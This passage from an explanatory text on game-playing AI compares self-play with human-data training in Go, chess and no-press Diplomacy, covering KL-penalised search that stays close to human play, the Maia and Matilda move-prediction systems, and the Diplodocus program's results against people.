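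Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of human data. DeepMind trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games from the KGS Go server. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. This compares self-play with imitation alone, because the human-trained network had no self-play training afterwards.

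The other comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method and network design but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. Master also used hand-made features and an older way of evaluating positions, so starting from human games may not be the reason it lost. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human games did not limit it to human level.

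### Search that stays close to human play

A program that plays differently from people can be a poor training partner and teammate. One solution is to let the program improve on the human policy but penalise it for moving too far from that policy.

Let h(a) be the probability that the human policy gives to move a. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) measures how far the program's policy π is from h:

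D(π, h) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / h(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are the same. The program then maximises

expected score − λ × D(π, h),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If the values Q(a) of the moves are known, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

If h gave every move the same probability, this would be the maximum-entropy player model used in inverse reinforcement learning. A learned h adds the habits of real players. The table shows how λ changes the choice between a popular move A, a slightly better move B, and an even better move C that people almost never play.

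| | Move A (value 0.50) | Move B (value 0.60) | Move C (value 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human policy | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| λ = 1 | 68% | 32% | 0.1% |
| λ = 0.1 | 46% | 53% | 0.5% |
| λ = 0.01 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

A moderate penalty makes the program prefer B, a move people often find, without making it play C often. A small penalty gives the strongest play, but the program no longer plays like people.

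AlphaGo's search formula has a similar effect, because the search stays close to the policy network when c is large and mostly follows Q when c is small. Jacob and colleagues used this formula to add a 50-simulation search to three Maia networks and to a Go network trained on professional games. They measured how often the moves chosen by the search matched those of the kind of player each network had learned from.

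| Network | Without search | With search, best setting of c | With search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia for ratings 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia for ratings 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia for ratings 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With some search settings, the network won more than 90% of games against the version without search and also predicted human moves better. A learned player can therefore become stronger and more humanlike at the same time, probably because strong players plan ahead and search reproduces some of that planning. In chess, search improved prediction more for stronger players, and more still when a network predicted players rated above those it had trained on. Earlier researchers had found that search made Maia less accurate, but they had used the settings of an ordinary engine.

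Jacob and colleagues did not test these programs against people. The results suggest that search could close the gap between the strongest Maia and the players it copies, but they don't measure how much of the gap remains.

### Matilda: an engine checks the human candidates

The system in *Matilda* uses search to improve a human policy's predictions for very strong players. It works in three steps.

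1. Maia-3 lists the 16 moves it considers most likely. This list contains the move actually played 99.7% of the time, even for players rated above 3000.
2. Stockfish evaluates only these 16 moves.
3. A small network uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. It learns from human games how much weight an evaluation deserves.

The third step makes Matilda different from an ordinary engine. If strong players often miss a certain kind of move, the network can learn to give those moves a low probability even when Stockfish rates them highly.

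In blitz games by players rated above 3000, the system raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. To find out how much of the improvement came from Stockfish, the author trained two versions on the same games, one with its evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the prediction error (the average of −log π) by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those rated above 3000. They helped most when Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided.

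Results below 2800 are weak evidence about whether weaker players calculate less, because most of those positions had no Stockfish evaluations. In the Go tests, which are more informative, search made almost no difference to predictions for amateurs but reduced the error by about 2% for professionals. The improvement was similar for professionals of 2014–15 and 2025, so it doesn't seem to depend on players having memorised engine moves.

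High ratings in the chess data can also be misleading. Before filtering, engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules supplied 76% to 98% of the positions in the sets for players rated above 3000. *Matilda* excludes these accounts, but any undetected engine users would make Stockfish's evaluations look more useful for predicting people than they are.

*Matilda* shows that the best players differ from a copy of them partly in calculation, which a program can add without more games. The paper measures how well its system predicts human moves, not how strongly it plays, so its results don't show that the system beats the players it learned from.

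### When the other players are people

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that learns a perfect strategy through self-play is safe against any opponent, including people. This guarantee fails in games that require cooperation, where players can coordinate in many different ways. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a program that learned to communicate only with itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

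Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and one player's units can support another's. In the no-press version, players can't talk and must signal their intentions through their moves.

In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further through self-play. Both the original and the self-play version beat the popular rule-based programs. But according to Bakhtin and colleagues, the self-play version did better than the original only among other self-play programs, and did worse among programs that imitated people.

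Jacob and colleagues added the KL penalty to a search that looks one turn ahead. With a λ of 0.1, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With a λ of 0.001, it scored slightly more than a search without the penalty and predicted human orders better. The small penalty may have raised the score by making the search's predictions of the other six players more realistic.

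Bakhtin and colleagues then kept the penalty throughout self-play. Each simulated player received either a large λ, to represent people who rely more on habit, or a small λ, to represent people who rely more on calculation. In real games, their program, Diplodocus, modeled the other players as such a mixture but used a small λ itself, so it could predict human habits in others without being bound by them.

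The table compares two versions of Diplodocus with programs that used human games differently. A player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares, so seven equally strong players would each average 14.3%.

| Program | Role of human games in training | Score among programs | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout self-play, with a lower minimum | 29% | 26% |
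| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout self-play, with a higher minimum | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | Learned to play against copies of the human policy | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Starting point for self-play only | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

The most informative comparison is DNVI, which started from networks trained on human games. That was not enough to keep it compatible with human-like players. Without a penalty for departing from human play, it moved away from that style during training and scored only slightly better than DORA, which had started from scratch.

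BRBot scored lower among programs for a different reason. A cloned policy makes some bad moves more often than people do, and a program trained only against cloned policies can learn to rely on those mistakes. Diplodocus trained against players that copied people but avoided many of the worst moves.

The scores against people come from a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third among the 43 participants with at least five games. Each program played only 50 games, and the standard error of about four percentage points is too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The scores from games among programs have a standard error of about one point, which is small enough to separate Diplodocus clearly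 from the other programs.

Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.
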